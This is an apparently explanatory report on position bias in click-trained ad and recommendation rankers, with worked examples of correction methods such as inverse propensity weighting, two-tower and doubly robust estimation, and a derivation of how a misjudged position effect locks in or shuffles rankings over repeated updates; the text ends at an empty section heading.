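# Feedback loops in ad ranking and recommender systems: how misjudged position effects lock in or shuffle rankings

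## How a ranking system learns from clicks on its own rankings

A ranking system decides the order of items on a page, such as search results, the ads around them, or films in a recommendation row. Many of these systems learn from users' clicks, which are plentiful and easy to collect. But clicks depend on where the system put an item as well as on the item itself, because people look at the top of a page more than the bottom and click there more readily. The *position effect* (many papers call it position bias) is the change in an item's chance of a click when the item moves to another place on the page but is otherwise unchanged. A system that learns from clicks has to estimate this effect. Because the system's own rankings influence the clicks it learns from, an error in the estimate carries over into the next ranking and then into the next batch of clicks.

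### Once round the loop

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes how a search advertising engine like the one behind Microsoft's Bing works. When a user types a query, the engine gathers the ads whose advertisers have bid on matching keywords. A bid is the most an advertiser will pay for one click. A statistical model estimates the probability of a click for each ad in each available place on the page. The engine multiplies each estimate by the ad's bid and picks the layout with the highest total, leaving out ads that score below a minimum.

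Suppose three shoe shops compete for one query (the figures are invented):

| Ad | Bid per click | Predicted click probability in the top place | Bid × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.50 | 8% | $0.12 |
| B | $2.00 | 5% | $0.10 |
| C | $4.00 | 2% | $0.08 |

The engine lists them in the order A, B, C, although C's owner bid the most. The click estimates also set the prices, so a mistaken estimate changes what advertisers pay as well as the order. Under the usual auction rule, an advertiser pays the smallest bid that would have kept its place. For A that is $1.25, because $1.25 times A's estimated click rate of 8% equals B's score of $0.10.

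The user now sees the page and clicks or does not. The log stores the query, the ads, their places and the clicks, but not how ad A would have done that day in third place. Engineers train the next version of the click model on that log, and the new version scores the ads for the next user. The *logging policy* is the ranking system that was running when the clicks came in, and researchers call it strong if it already places relevant items high. Bottou and colleagues point out that the scores alter the data available for later training. The scores also affect whether users come back and what advertisers bid next month.

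*Position Auctions with Externalities and Brand Effects* (Hummel and McAfee, 2014), written at Google and Microsoft, describes ranking by bid times predicted clicks as the standard arrangement in both research and practice. Recommender systems have no bids, so in the simplest case they order items by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that a user will click, play or read. The rest of the loop is the same. The problem can also occur in layouts other than a vertical list. People scan Netflix's rows from left to right, according to the practitioner's guide *How to Measure and Mitigate Position Bias*, so the left end of a row is like the top of a list.

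### The position-based model

The simplest way to describe the influence of place splits a click into two events. The user has to look at the item, and then has to want it. The *position-based model* gives each event its own probability and multiplies them:

P(click on item *i* in position *k*) = *e*ₖ × *r*ᵢ

Here *e*ₖ is the *examination probability*, the chance that a user looks at position *k*, and *r*ᵢ is the *relevance* of item *i*, the chance that a user clicks it after looking at it. For a given query, examination depends only on the position, and relevance depends only on the item. Relevance here measures only how well an item attracts clicks, so the formula would rate highly the deceptive ads that Bottou and colleagues mention, which draw many clicks and lead to spam sites.

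Suppose users look at the three ad places with probabilities 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Ad A has a relevance of 0.10, so in first place its *click-through rate*, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the engine showed it, will be 0.8 × 0.10 = 8%, as the engine predicted. Ad B has a true relevance of 0.12, which is higher than the engine's estimate, and in second place its click-through rate will be 0.4 × 0.12 = 4.8%. Over a thousand searches, A collects about 80 clicks and B about 48. If the two ads were swapped, B would collect about 96 and A about 40. The ad in first place gets far more clicks in either order, even when it is the less relevant one.

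Hummel and McAfee call this product form "almost universal" in work on ad auctions. *CLAX* (2025), a paper on a software library for click models, still lists the position-based model among the popular ones. The model is popular partly because it simplifies computation. If position affects every ad by the same factor, the engine can give each ad one number and sort. If the ads on a page affect one another's clicks, the engine may have to try every possible arrangement, and it has little time to do so because the page must load in a fraction of a second.

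### How researchers established the position effect

Raw click counts cannot measure the position effect. *How to Measure and Mitigate Position Bias* reports that Google's first result gets ten times as many clicks as the tenth, but Google also tries to put the best result first, so the ratio reflects both position and quality. Separating the two requires moving a result and measuring how its clicks change.

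*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reports a study in which an eye tracker recorded where people looked as they searched. In the first phase, 34 Cornell undergraduates, 29 of them with usable recordings, used Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. They looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked the top one far more. Attention dropped after about the sixth result, where the visible part of the page usually ended.

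The gap between looking and clicking has two possible explanations: Google's first result may have been better, or the students may have preferred it because it came first. The second phase was designed to distinguish between them. Another 22 students (16 with usable recordings) searched through a server that altered the page, and none of them suspected it. One group saw Google's original order, one saw the top two results swapped, and one saw the whole list in reverse order. Human judges separately ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked.

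*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) gives the fuller analysis. In the swapped group, when the better of the top two results came first, users clicked only that result 15 times and only the other once. When the better result came second, they clicked only that result 7 times and only the worse one above it 10 times. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003), and the group with Google's own order showed the same pattern. Relevance still mattered a good deal, as users went further down the page when the top results were poor. The average clicked result was at rank 4.03 when the list was reversed, compared with 2.66 in the normal order.

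These counts come from a handful of students who each ran many searches. The test treats those searches as independent, so the p-value is probably too low. The experiment is good evidence that position affects clicks on ordinary search results, but weak evidence of how large the effect is. It did not cover ads, because the server removed them from the pages.

*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (2008) is a Microsoft study by Craswell, Taylor, Onno Zoeter and Bill Ramsey. For a subset of users of a major search engine, the researchers swapped adjacent results on the first page of the live ranking, such as the first and second or the ninth and tenth. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) puts the number of data sets at over 100,000. The researchers then tested which of four explanations best predicted the observed clicks. The first was that position makes no difference,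 and the second was that some users click on the top result indiscriminately. The third, the position-based model, was that attention decays down the page. The fourth, the *cascade model*, was that users go through the list one result at a time and leave at the first that looks worthwhile.

The cascade model predicted clicks best overall. The position-based model, though widely used, barely improved on the baseline assumption that position has no effect. The cascade model's lead came from the top few ranks, and from the fourth result down it predicted worse than the baseline. Craswell and his co-authors took this to mean that the position effect is small at lower ranks and that clicks there are too rare to give stable estimates. According to the blog post *Papers from WSDM 2008 on click position bias and social bookmark data* (2007), they also suggested that people may read a page in two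 ways, taking the first good result near the top or, if there is none, looking over the whole list before clicking.

A similar comparison on another kind of list gave both models even less support. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) examined the short clickable answers that a search engine offers when it asks what the user meant, comparing click rates on adjacent answers in both orders. A baseline that assumes position has no effect fell well short of the best possible prediction, but neither the position-based nor the cascade model did much better. There is therefore solid evidence that position affects clicks, but much less agreement about how.

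### Where the position-based model is too simple

The cascade result points to one gap: whether a user reaches a result depends on what stood above it. Guo, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search*, write the cascade model as

P(click in position *i*) = *r*ᵢ × (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ᵢ₋₁)

where *r*₁ is the relevance of whatever stands first, and so on down. Take a result in second place with a relevance of 0.3. Below a weak result with a relevance of 0.1, 90% of users reach it and 27% click. Below a strong one with a relevance of 0.6, only 40% reach it and 12% click. The position-based model has a single examination probability for second place. It can be right on average and wrong on both pages.

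The cascade model allows only one click per search. Guo and colleagues extended it by adding a chance that the user returns to the list after a click. They tested the extended model on millions of searches from July 2008, without moving any results, and it fitted best. A model that ignored position and used each result's click-through rate as its relevance fitted almost as well (an average log-likelihood of −1.401 per search, against −1.327 for the extended model, where higher is better). A likely reason is that most results in an unaltered log stay in roughly the same position, so a model can attribute clicks caused by position to the result itself and still predict well.

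The evidence of such dependence is thinner for ads. Bottou and colleagues took 4,000 Bing pages and compared clicks on the second ad when the top ad was strong and when it was weak. Overall, the second ad's click-through rate was higher below a strong top ad (7.5%) than below a weak one (6.2%), probably because some searches are more commercial and bring more clicks to every ad. When the researchers split the pages by the second ad's own predicted clicks, its rate was lower below a strong top ad than below a weak one, at 4.8% against 5.1% for unpromising second ads and 15.6% against 18.1% for promising ones. This is consistent with users stopping once they are satisfied. But the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and Bottou and colleagues warn that other hidden causes could reverse them again. Separately, Hummel and McAfee cite earlier evidence that well-known brands lose less from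 a low position than unknown ones do. If so, no single discount for second place is right for every ad.

Trust is the other main factor that the position-based model leaves out. Joachims and colleagues suspected that their students clicked the top result because they relied on Google to have put the best one there, and they named this *trust bias*. In the strict reading of the model, two places that users look at equally often have no position effect between them, but the swapped pages showed a large one. Examination probabilities taken directly from eye tracking would therefore have made the gap between first and second place far too small. Estimating them from clicks partly corrects this, because the estimate for first place then includes some of the effect of trust. The correction is incomplete because *An Offline Metric for the Debiasedness of Click Models* (2023) describes trust bias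 as clicks on top results regardless of their relevance, and such clicks do not scale with relevance as the formula requires.

These gaps affect how well a ranker learns. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation* (2020) trained a ranker with a correction based on the position-based model, once on clicks from simulated users who behaved as that model assumes and once on clicks from simulated users who read down the list and let each click affect the next. With the same queries and number of clicks, the ranker trained on the second group's clicks was clearly worse. The position-based model is still useful because it reduces the position effect to one number per position, so we can study what happens when that number is wrong.

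Ad B's ranking depends on whether the engineers correct for position. The engine had predicted a click-through rate of 5% for B in the top place, and the log now shows 4.8% in second place. If the engineers retrain on plain click-through rates, the prediction looks confirmed and B stays second. If they account for second place halving an ad's clicks, 4.8% there means 9.6% at the top. B's score then rises from $0.10 to about $0.19, and B overtakes A. The same 48 clicks support either ranking because the log does not show whether they were due to the ad or to its place.

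## How rankers correct clicks for position

Every correction rests on a figure, stated or hidden, for how many clicks an item loses by standing low on the page. The methods differ in where that figure comes from and in how they use it. They are easiest to compare on one small log. Suppose the shoe shops' ads ran for 1,000 searches in the order A, B, C, with the same examination probabilities as before (0.8, 0.4 and 0.2):

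| Ad | Place | Clicks in 1,000 searches | Click-through rate | True relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 80 | 8% | 0.10 |
| B | Second | 48 | 4.8% | 0.12 |
| C | Third | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 |

Engineers can see every column except the last. Leaving bids aside, a good correction should put B ahead of A.

### Clicks over expected clicks

One simple correction compares an ad's clicks with the number an average ad would have received in the same places:

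score = clicks on the ad ÷ sum of the average click-through rates of the places where it appeared

The method scores an ad by dividing its clicks by its expected clicks. To get the expected clicks, it adds up the average click rate for the ad's place each time the engine showed the ad. The averages come from all ads and all queries. *Position Bias in Features* (Demsyn-Jones, 2024) traces the method to work by Zhang and Jones in 2007. Suppose the averages are 8%, 3% and 1% for the three places. Ad A should then have received 80 clicks and did, so it scores 1.0. Ad B should have received 30 and received 48, so it scores 1.6. Ad C scores 0.5.

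B overtakes A, but by too much, since B is only 1.2 times as relevant as A. The average drops from 8% to 3% partly because of position and partly because the engine tends to put weaker ads second, so the averages overestimate the position effect. As a result, the expected clicks for low places are too few, and ads there score too high. Averages that dropped too little between places would have the opposite effect. If the averages came from the three-ad log alone, each ad would be compared with itself and would score exactly 1.

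In Demsyn-Jones's simulations, using observed click rates to measure the position effect led to very poor rankings. He concludes that estimating the effect accurately matters more than choosing a particular formula.

### Inverse propensity weighting

*Inverse propensity weighting* divides each click by the assumed examination probability of the place where it happened. ("Propensity" is another name for that probability.) For an ad that appeared *n* times,

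estimated relevance = (1/*n*) × Σ (click ÷ *ê*ₖ)

where the sum runs over the *n* showings, "click" is 1 or 0, and *ê*ₖ is the assumed examination probability of the ad's place *k* on that showing. With the correct values, each click in second place counts as 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 clicks. B's 48 clicks become 120, which gives a relevance of 0.12. The same sum gives 0.10 for A and 0.025 for C.

In the position-based model, the chance of a click is *e*ₖ × *r*ᵢ, so the average value of click ÷ *ê*ₖ is *r*ᵢ × *e*ₖ ÷ *ê*ₖ. If the assumed probability *ê*ₖ equals the true probability *e*ₖ, the two cancel and leave *r*ᵢ, so the correction removes the effect of position. It also requires *e*ₖ to be above zero, because no weight can recover clicks from a position that nobody looks at.

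The same expression gives the direction of any error. Hager, de Rijke and Zoeter (2022), in *Are Neural Click Models Pointwise IPS Rankers?*, derive it for click models that multiply examination by relevance as well. If we keep first place at 0.8 and vary the assumption about second place, B's estimate changes as follows:

| Assumed examination of second place | Position effect | B's estimated relevance | Outcome against A (0.10) |
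|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Underestimated | 0.08 | A stays first |
| 0.4 | Correct | 0.12 | B moves up |
| 0.2 | Overestimated | 0.24 | B moves up with twice its true relevance |

The order changes at 0.48. An overestimate doesn't harm the order here because B really is better. But an ad with a true relevance of 0.08 would receive 32 clicks in second place, and the same overestimate would put its estimated relevance at 0.16 and wrongly rank it above A.

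*Learning to Rank with Selection Bias in Personal Search* (Wang, Bendersky and colleagues, 2016) and *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) brought this weighting into ranker training. In the second paper, each click adds a penalty equal to the clicked item's rank in the new ordering, divided by the examination probability of the position where the user clicked it. A click far down the page therefore does more to raise its item than a click at the top. The ranker learns from the features of queries and items, so unlike older click models, it does not need many instances of the same query.

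The price is a high variance. A click is either 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing, and the average of (click ÷ *e*ₖ)² is *r*ᵢ ÷ *e*ₖ. The variance of one weighted showing is then

*r*ᵢ ÷ *e*ₖ − *r*ᵢ²

For B, the variance is 0.14 in first place, 0.29 in second and 0.59 in third. In a place that only 2% of users look at, a single click counts as 50 and the variance is about 6. Even if the position effect is known exactly, 1,000 searches are not enough to tell whether B is better than A, because the estimated gap is 0.02 and its standard error is also 0.02.

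A common remedy is *clipping*, which means never dividing by less than some minimum. Clipping reduces the variance but deliberately underestimates the position effect at the bottom of the page. Joachims and colleagues found that clipping helped when clicks were few. They also simulated clicks in which examination fell in proportion to 1 ÷ rank, then tested rankers that assumed a different rate of fall. Rankers that assumed a gentler fall did much better than rankers with no correction, but assuming a steeper fall could do real harm. Engineers therefore have a statistical reason to err towards too little correction. But the experiment covered only one round of training, so it did not test what happens when the new rankings produce the next batch of clicks.

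### Doubly robust estimation

Oosterhuis (2023), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, reduces the variance by starting from a prediction. A regression model first predicts the item's relevance, *m*, and the weighted clicks only have to correct that prediction. For an item that always stands in the same place, the idea comes down to

estimated relevance = *m* + (click-through rate − *ê*ₖ × *m*) ÷ *w*

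where *w* is *ê*ₖ or, with clipping, the minimum. Take an ad with a relevance of 0.12 in a place that 2% of users look at, so that its click-through rate is 0.24%. With a minimum of 0.1, plain weighting gives 0.0024 ÷ 0.1 = 0.024, a fifth of the true value. Starting from a prediction of 0.10, the doubly robust formula gives 0.104. In Oosterhuis's simulations of five-item rankings, the full method needed fewer than a million logged interactions to match what inverse propensity weighting achieved with a billion.

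The method is "doubly" robust because it stays unbiased if it has either a correct regression model or a correct estimate of how often the logging policy put each item in each place. Neither one protects against a wrong position effect. Suppose the regression model predicts B's relevance perfectly, but the engineers assume 0.2 for second place. The method then estimates B's relevance as 0.12 + (0.048 − 0.024) ÷ 0.2 = 0.24 instead of 0.12, the same error as before.

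Oosterhuis also allows for users' trust in top results. His click model is *α*ₖ × relevance + *β*ₖ, where *β*ₖ covers clicks on items that the user does not prefer. Dividing by *α*ₖ does not remove these clicks, so the correction has to subtract *β*ₖ first. *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2019) had already found that inverse propensity weighting alone is ill-suited to this kind of noise. If *β*ₖ is largest at the top and engineers leave it out, the top item gets credit for clicks caused by its position.

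### Position as a model input

Engineers can also correct for position within the click model by adding position to its inputs, alongside the query, the user and the ad, and training it to predict the logged clicks. *Unbiased Ad Click Prediction for Position-aware Advertising Systems* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls this the positional approach. It suits advertising because, unlike methods that learn only the order of items, it produces a click probability that the engine can multiply by a bid.

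The difficulty is that the ads do not yet have positions when they are ranked. Yuan and colleagues consider searching through all arrangements too slow. A hundred ads, for example, can fill three places in 970,200 ways. A common shortcut is to enter the same position for every ad, usually first place, and sort the ads by the predictions.

If the model has learned that moving from second place to first doubles an ad's clicks, B again wins, with 9.6% against A's 8%. If it has learned that the move raises clicks by only a third, it predicts 6.4% for B, and A stays first. If it has learned that the move quadruples clicks, it predicts 19.2% for B. An error in the position effect is harder to notice when the model learns the effect than when someone enters it by hand. Accurate predictions do not rule out an error either. Because A was always first and B always second, a model that attributes the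 whole difference in clicks to the ads themselves fits the log just as well.

The choice of fixed position can also affect the ranking. If the model has learned that famous brands lose fewer clicks from a low position, setting every ad's position to third favours those brands more than setting it to first.

### The two-tower model

A *two-tower model* keeps position and relevance separate so that the engine can discard the position part when it ranks. One part of the model, or tower, turns the position into a number *θ*ₖ. The other turns the features of the query and the item into a number *γ*ᵢ. In the most common version, training adds the two:

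P(click) = σ(*θ*ₖ + *γ*ᵢ), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1; the *e* in its formula is the mathematical constant 2.718…. The engine then ranks by *γ*ᵢ alone. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) cites uses of two-tower models at Airbnb, YouTube and Yandex.

We convert each click-through rate *p* in the log back into the formula's sum, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which is −2.44 for A and −2.99 for B. If we set the position term for first place to 0, A's relevance term is −2.44, and B's is −2.99 minus the position term for second place. The correct position term is about −0.74, which makes B's relevance term −2.25, higher than A's. If we underestimate the position effect and use −0.3, B's relevance term is −2.69, which is lower than A's, and if we overestimate it and use −1.5, B's rises to −1.49.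 Any error in the position term changes the relevance term by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Adding inside a sigmoid is not quite the same as multiplying probabilities. Halving A's click-through rate from 8% to 4% lowers the sum inside the sigmoid by 0.74, but halving a very popular item's rate from 72% to 36% lowers it by 1.52. No single term for second place fits both, so the additive model is misspecified even if users follow the position-based model exactly. The mismatch is small for ads, which rarely attract many clicks, but it could be considerable for a search result that most users want.

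*Revisiting two tower models for unbiased learning to rank*, by Bendersky and colleagues at Google (2022), raised the broader objection that users behave differently from one another, so it may be impossible to separate out the effect of position at all. If half the users look only at first place and the other half look at everything, an ad that appeals equally to both groups loses half its clicks when it drops to second place, while an ad that appeals only to the second group loses none. The researchers report that additive models sometimes do worse than models with no correction, and that more flexible models beat additive ones in offline experiments.

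The position-based model multiplies an item's relevance by the chance that a user looks at its position, which causes a different problem. In their 2022 comparison, Hager and colleagues consider two items with the same input features. One has a relevance of 0.1 and is shown where every user looks, and the other has a relevance of 0.9 and is shown where 10% of users look. Inverse propensity weighting estimates the relevance of both as 0.5, the average. The position-based model settles at about 0.16, because items in low positions have little influence on its training. This favours items at the top even though the model is given the exact position effect.

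### Learning position and relevance from the same clicks

Inverse propensity weighting requires the probability that users examine each position. Engineers can measure these probabilities by randomly changing the order of items, but this shows some users worse pages. Joint estimation avoids this experiment by learning the position effect and relevance together from ordinary clicks. A two-tower model does this because training adjusts both towers at once.

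Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, start from a symmetry. Dividing clicks by examination gives relevance, and dividing clicks by relevance gives examination. Their *dual learning algorithm* trains a ranker and a position model side by side. Both begin with all scores equal, and for each batch of searches the algorithm

1. converts the scores of both models into probabilities;
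2. updates the ranker, multiplying each click by the estimated examination of first place divided by that of the clicked place;
3. updates the position model, multiplying each click by the estimated relevance of the first item divided by that of the clicked item.

It repeats these steps until the scores settle. Ai and colleagues also show how an error in the ranker passes into the position model. In simplified form,

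estimated *e*₁/*e*ₖ = true *e*₁/*e*ₖ × (true *r*₁/*r*ₖ ÷ the ranker's *r*₁/*r*ₖ)

where *r*₁ and *r*ₖ are the relevance of the items in first place and in place *k*. If the ranker gives the top item too much credit, the position effect comes out too small, and if it gives too little, the position effect comes out too large.

On the three-ad log, either error reproduces itself. Suppose the ranker scores A and B as equally relevant. The position model then estimates that users look at first place 1.67 times as often as second, when the true figure is 2. Correcting B's clicks by that ratio gives B a relevance of 0.10, the same as A's, which matches the ranker's starting scores. If the ranker had started with B twice as relevant as A, the clicks would have fit that too. When the algorithm starts from equal scores, with a separate score for each ad, it estimates that first place gets 1.29 times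 the attention of second and that A is 1.29 times as relevant as B. Both estimates are wrong. Ai and colleagues argue that the algorithm finds the best ranker and position model when each has a single best answer given the other. That condition is too weak for this log, because every guess about one has a matching answer for the other.

Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, take another route, *expectation-maximization*, which alternates between guessing what the log does not record and re-estimating the model from the guesses. Clicks do not reveal whether a user who ignored an ad had looked at it. For an unclicked showing, the position-based model puts the chance that the user looked at

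*e*ₖ × (1 − *r*ᵢ) ÷ (1 − *e*ₖ × *r*ᵢ)

Suppose the current guesses are a 0.4 chance that users look at second place and a 0.12 chance that they click B if they look. The procedure then estimates that users looked at the ad in 352 of its 952 unclicked showings. Adding the 48 clicks makes 400 looks in 1,000 searches, so the new estimate for second place is again 0.4. But guesses of 0.2 and 0.24 would also stay the same, with 152 + 48 = 200 looks. The procedure updates relevance similarly, but it fits a regression on the features of queries and items instead of estimating each item separately. The regression can help when similar items appear in different places, because it must then account for the difference in their clicks.

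### What work since 2025 has added

Recent papers mostly keep these formulas and examine where they fail. Hager and colleagues (2025) show that if each item appears in only one position, a two-tower model can add any amount to a position term, subtract it from the relevance terms of the items shown there, and predict the same clicks. They also show that a misspecified model can err further when its prediction errors are related to where the logging policy puts items.

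One way to limit this second problem is to divide each record's training weight by the share of times the logging policy put that item in that place. If an item stood first in 900 searches and second in 100, the two places then count equally in total. Unlike inverse propensity weighting, which corrects for uneven attention, this method corrects for uneven placement. In simulations it reduced the influence of the logging policy, but some bias remained because the model's form was still wrong. It did not help when the logging policy never varied its order.

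Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, account for differences in how likely users are to look at each position. In their example, users on average look at second place with probability 0.4, but the only user who enters a certain query looks there with probability 0.5. Dividing that user's clicks by 0.4 overstates the relevance of second-place results by a quarter. Dividing by each user's own probability would fix the bias but raise the variance, because some users rarely look far down. Their method instead divides by the average probability among the users who enter each query.

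Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, combine doubly robust estimation with a training penalty for relevance scores that carry traces of position and trust bias. On a Yahoo benchmark with both biases, their ranker scored 0.740 on a measure of how well the top ten results are ordered (1 is perfect), against 0.715 for the dual learning algorithm. Its estimates of how likely users are to examine each result improved less, with an average error of 0.237 compared with 0.248. Some of that error may be a difference of scale, which does not affect the order. Still, a better ranking is weak evidence that a system has learned the position effect, and Gong and colleagues note that clicks alone generally do not reveal errors in the examination probabilities.

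## What a wrong position estimate does over repeated updates

A wrong estimate of the position effect can put two ads in the wrong order after one round of training, as it did with the shoe shops. In later rounds, if the system underestimates the effect, the top item tends to stay on top even when a better one sits below it. If the system overestimates the effect, two similar items keep trading places.

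Both results follow from a model with two items and two slots. The derivation is this report's own, although earlier authors describe parts of each result. Research on misjudged position effects often uses a fixed log of clicks. For example, *Generalized Position-Based Model* (Knyazev, Bellini and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of evaluating a new ranking from old clicks when the assumed position effect is wrong by various amounts. In the model below, the new ranking produces the next batch of clicks.

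### Two items and two slots

Users always look at slot 1 and look at slot 2 with probability *p*. The system uses the correct probability for slot 1 but assumes *q* for slot 2. Clicks follow the position-based model, so an item with relevance *r* has a click-through rate of *r* in slot 1 and *p* × *r* in slot 2.

After each round of searches, the system estimates relevance by inverse propensity weighting and puts the item with the higher estimate in slot 1 for the next round. To begin with, suppose that it uses only the latest round's clicks, and that each round has so many searches that chance plays no part. The estimates are then

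- for the item in slot 1: *r*
- for the item in slot 2: (*p* × *r*) ÷ *q* = *m* × *r*, where *m* = *p* ÷ *q*

The number *m* measures the error. It equals 1 if the system has the right position effect. It is below 1 if *q* is too high, which means that the system underestimates the position effect and corrects too little. It is above 1 if *q* is too low and the system corrects too much. The top item keeps its place only if

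relevance of the top item > *m* × relevance of the lower item

Call the items A and B, with relevances *r*A and *r*B. (They are new items, not the shoe ads.) The order with A on top lasts if *r*A ÷ *r*B is greater than *m*. The order with B on top lasts if *r*A ÷ *r*B is less than 1 ÷ *m*. If *m* is 1, only the order with the better item on top can last. Otherwise the outcome depends on how similar the items are:

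| Error | Items count as similar if *r*A ÷ *r*B is between | Similar items | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position effect underestimated (*m* < 1) | *m* and 1 ÷ *m* | Both orders last | Only the right order lasts |
| Position effect overestimated (*m* > 1) | 1 ÷ *m* and *m* | Neither order lasts | Only the right order lasts |

A larger error widens the range. If the true probability is 0.5 and the system assumes 0.45, the range runs from 0.9 to 1.11, so only items within about 11% of each other are affected. If it assumes 0.3, the range runs from 0.6 to 1.67.

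### One round in numbers

Suppose A has a relevance of 0.10 and B has a relevance of 0.08, so A is 1.25 times as relevant, and users look at slot 2 half the time. The table shows what the system does next under two wrong assumptions.

| Assumed *q* | Current order | A's estimate | B's estimate | Next order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (*m* = 0.625) | A above B | 0.10 | 0.05 | A above B |
| 0.8 (*m* = 0.625) | B above A | 0.0625 | 0.08 | B above A |
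| 0.3 (*m* = 1.67) | A above B | 0.10 | 0.133 | B above A |
| 0.3 (*m* = 1.67) | B above A | 0.167 | 0.08 | A above B |

The second row shows lock-in. A is the better item, but the system gives it an estimate of 0.0625 and leaves it in slot 2. The next round has the same order, so it produces the same clicks and the same mistaken estimate. To move up, A would need a relevance above 0.128, or above 0.16 with no correction (*q* = 1). *Nudging neural click prediction models to pay attention to position* describes this half of the problem. An item that did badly because it was low on the page can look like a poor item, so the system keeps making the same choices.

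More data makes the wrong order harder to escape, because the estimates become more precise but still measure the wrong quantity. With 1,000 searches per round, A would get the higher estimate by luck in about one round in 13. It would then almost never lose the top position, because its estimate would lead B's by 0.05, whereas B had led by only 0.0175. With 10,000 searches per round, such a lucky round would occur less than once in 100,000 rounds.

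The last two rows show the opposite failure. Whichever item is in slot 2 gets the higher estimate and moves up, which puts the other item in slot 2, so the two keep swapping places for as long as the system keeps its assumption. The estimates still reflect A's true advantage, since A scores 0.167 from slot 2 and B only 0.133. But the system never compares those two figures, because A and B are never in slot 2 in the same round.

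### Averaging all past clicks

Strict alternation depends on the system forgetting earlier rounds. Suppose that it keeps its logs instead and averages each item's corrected clicks over all rounds so far. If A has been in slot 1 for a share *x* of the rounds, the averages are

- for A: *r*A × (*x* + *m*(1 − *x*))
- for B: *r*B × ((1 − *x*) + *m* × *x*)

If *m* is above 1, time in slot 1 lowers an item's average, because its corrected clicks there come in more slowly than they would in slot 2. A's average therefore falls as A spends more time on top, and B's rises. When B's average becomes higher, B takes the slot and the process reverses. A's share moves towards the value at which the averages are equal:

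*x* = (*m* × *r*A − *r*B) ÷ ((*m* − 1)(*r*A + *r*B))

With *q* = 0.3, this gives 0.0867 ÷ 0.12, or 72%. Both averages settle at about 0.119, above either item's true relevance. The system then records the two items as equally good, although one is 25% better.

The better item's share of slot 1 falls as the error grows:

| Assumed *q* (true value 0.5) | *m* | A's long-run share of slot 1 |
|---|---|---|
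| 0.45 | 1.11 | 100% |
| 0.30 | 1.67 | 72% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.10 | 5 | 58% |

As *m* grows without limit, the share approaches *r*A ÷ (*r*A + *r*B), which is 56% here. The better item keeps only a small advantage under an extreme overestimate.

The shares depend on how the system averages. It could instead divide an item's total clicks by its total expected attention, as the clicks-over-expected-clicks method does. With *q* = 0.3, A would then hold slot 1 for 76% of the rounds, and the two items would still keep swapping places.

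An older way of learning from clicks comes close to the extreme case. If a user skips the top item and clicks the one below, the system records a preference for the lower item. A click on the top item doesn't show a preference over the lower one, because the user may never have looked at the lower one, so every recorded preference goes against the current order. Joachims and colleagues point out that rankers trained on such preferences tend to reverse the order that users saw unless engineers add further rules. In the two-item model, a system that gave slot 1 to the item with more of these preferences would have A on top 56% of the time.

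### Early luck when the correction is too small

If *m* is below 1, the same formula gives a balance point, but the system moves away from it because time in slot 1 now raises an item's average. With *q* = 0.8, the balance point is where A has been in slot 1 for 26% of the rounds. Above 26%, A has the higher average, so it keeps slot 1 and its share grows. Below 26%, B keeps the slot and A's share falls towards zero.

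The better item, A, can win even if it starts out on top less than half the time, but the first few clicks can decide the outcome. Suppose the system makes no correction, updates after every search and breaks ties at random. If A leads by one click, B has a 37.5% chance of ever drawing level, compared with a 61% chance for A if B leads by one. If both start with no clicks, B ends up permanently on top about one time in three. Assuming *q* = 0.8 reduces that chance only to roughly one in four.

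*Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, by Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic, proves a more general result for items whose scores grow by random amounts that depend only on the current order. An order can last forever only if each item gains score faster, on average, than every item below it. For corrected clicks in two slots, this condition is the inequality above, where the top item gains *r* per search and the lower one gains *m* times its own relevance.

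Their other main theorem is that the order eventually stops changing if at least one item in every pair tends to extend its lead whenever it is ahead. With *m* below 1, the better item always meets this condition, so the order must eventually freeze, although the theorem does not determine which order it will be. Because every item always has some chance of a click, each order that can last has some chance of being the final one, whatever the starting scores.

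Analytis and colleagues apply the theorems to pages that rank links by raw click counts, as Reddit once did with upvotes on comments. They conclude that less relevant links can end up permanently above better ones, and that this is more likely if the position effect is strong. They add that even in a system that corrects for attention, the leader can keep an advantage if an item's popularity itself makes users value it more, as it might for a social networking app. In the two-item model, if being on top makes users 25% more likely to click an item they have looked at, a system with the right examination probabilities would behave as if *m* were 0.8.

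For overestimation, the closest earlier result is by Hill and colleagues, which Analytis and his co-authors discuss. Someone keeps adding red or black balls to an urn, and the chance of each colour depends only on which colour is ahead. If neither colour can hold a lead, the urn ends up half red and half black. This even split corresponds to the two averages becoming equal. A must be on top in 72% of the rounds to keep its average down to B's, so the split does not represent equal time on top.

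### How random the shuffling is

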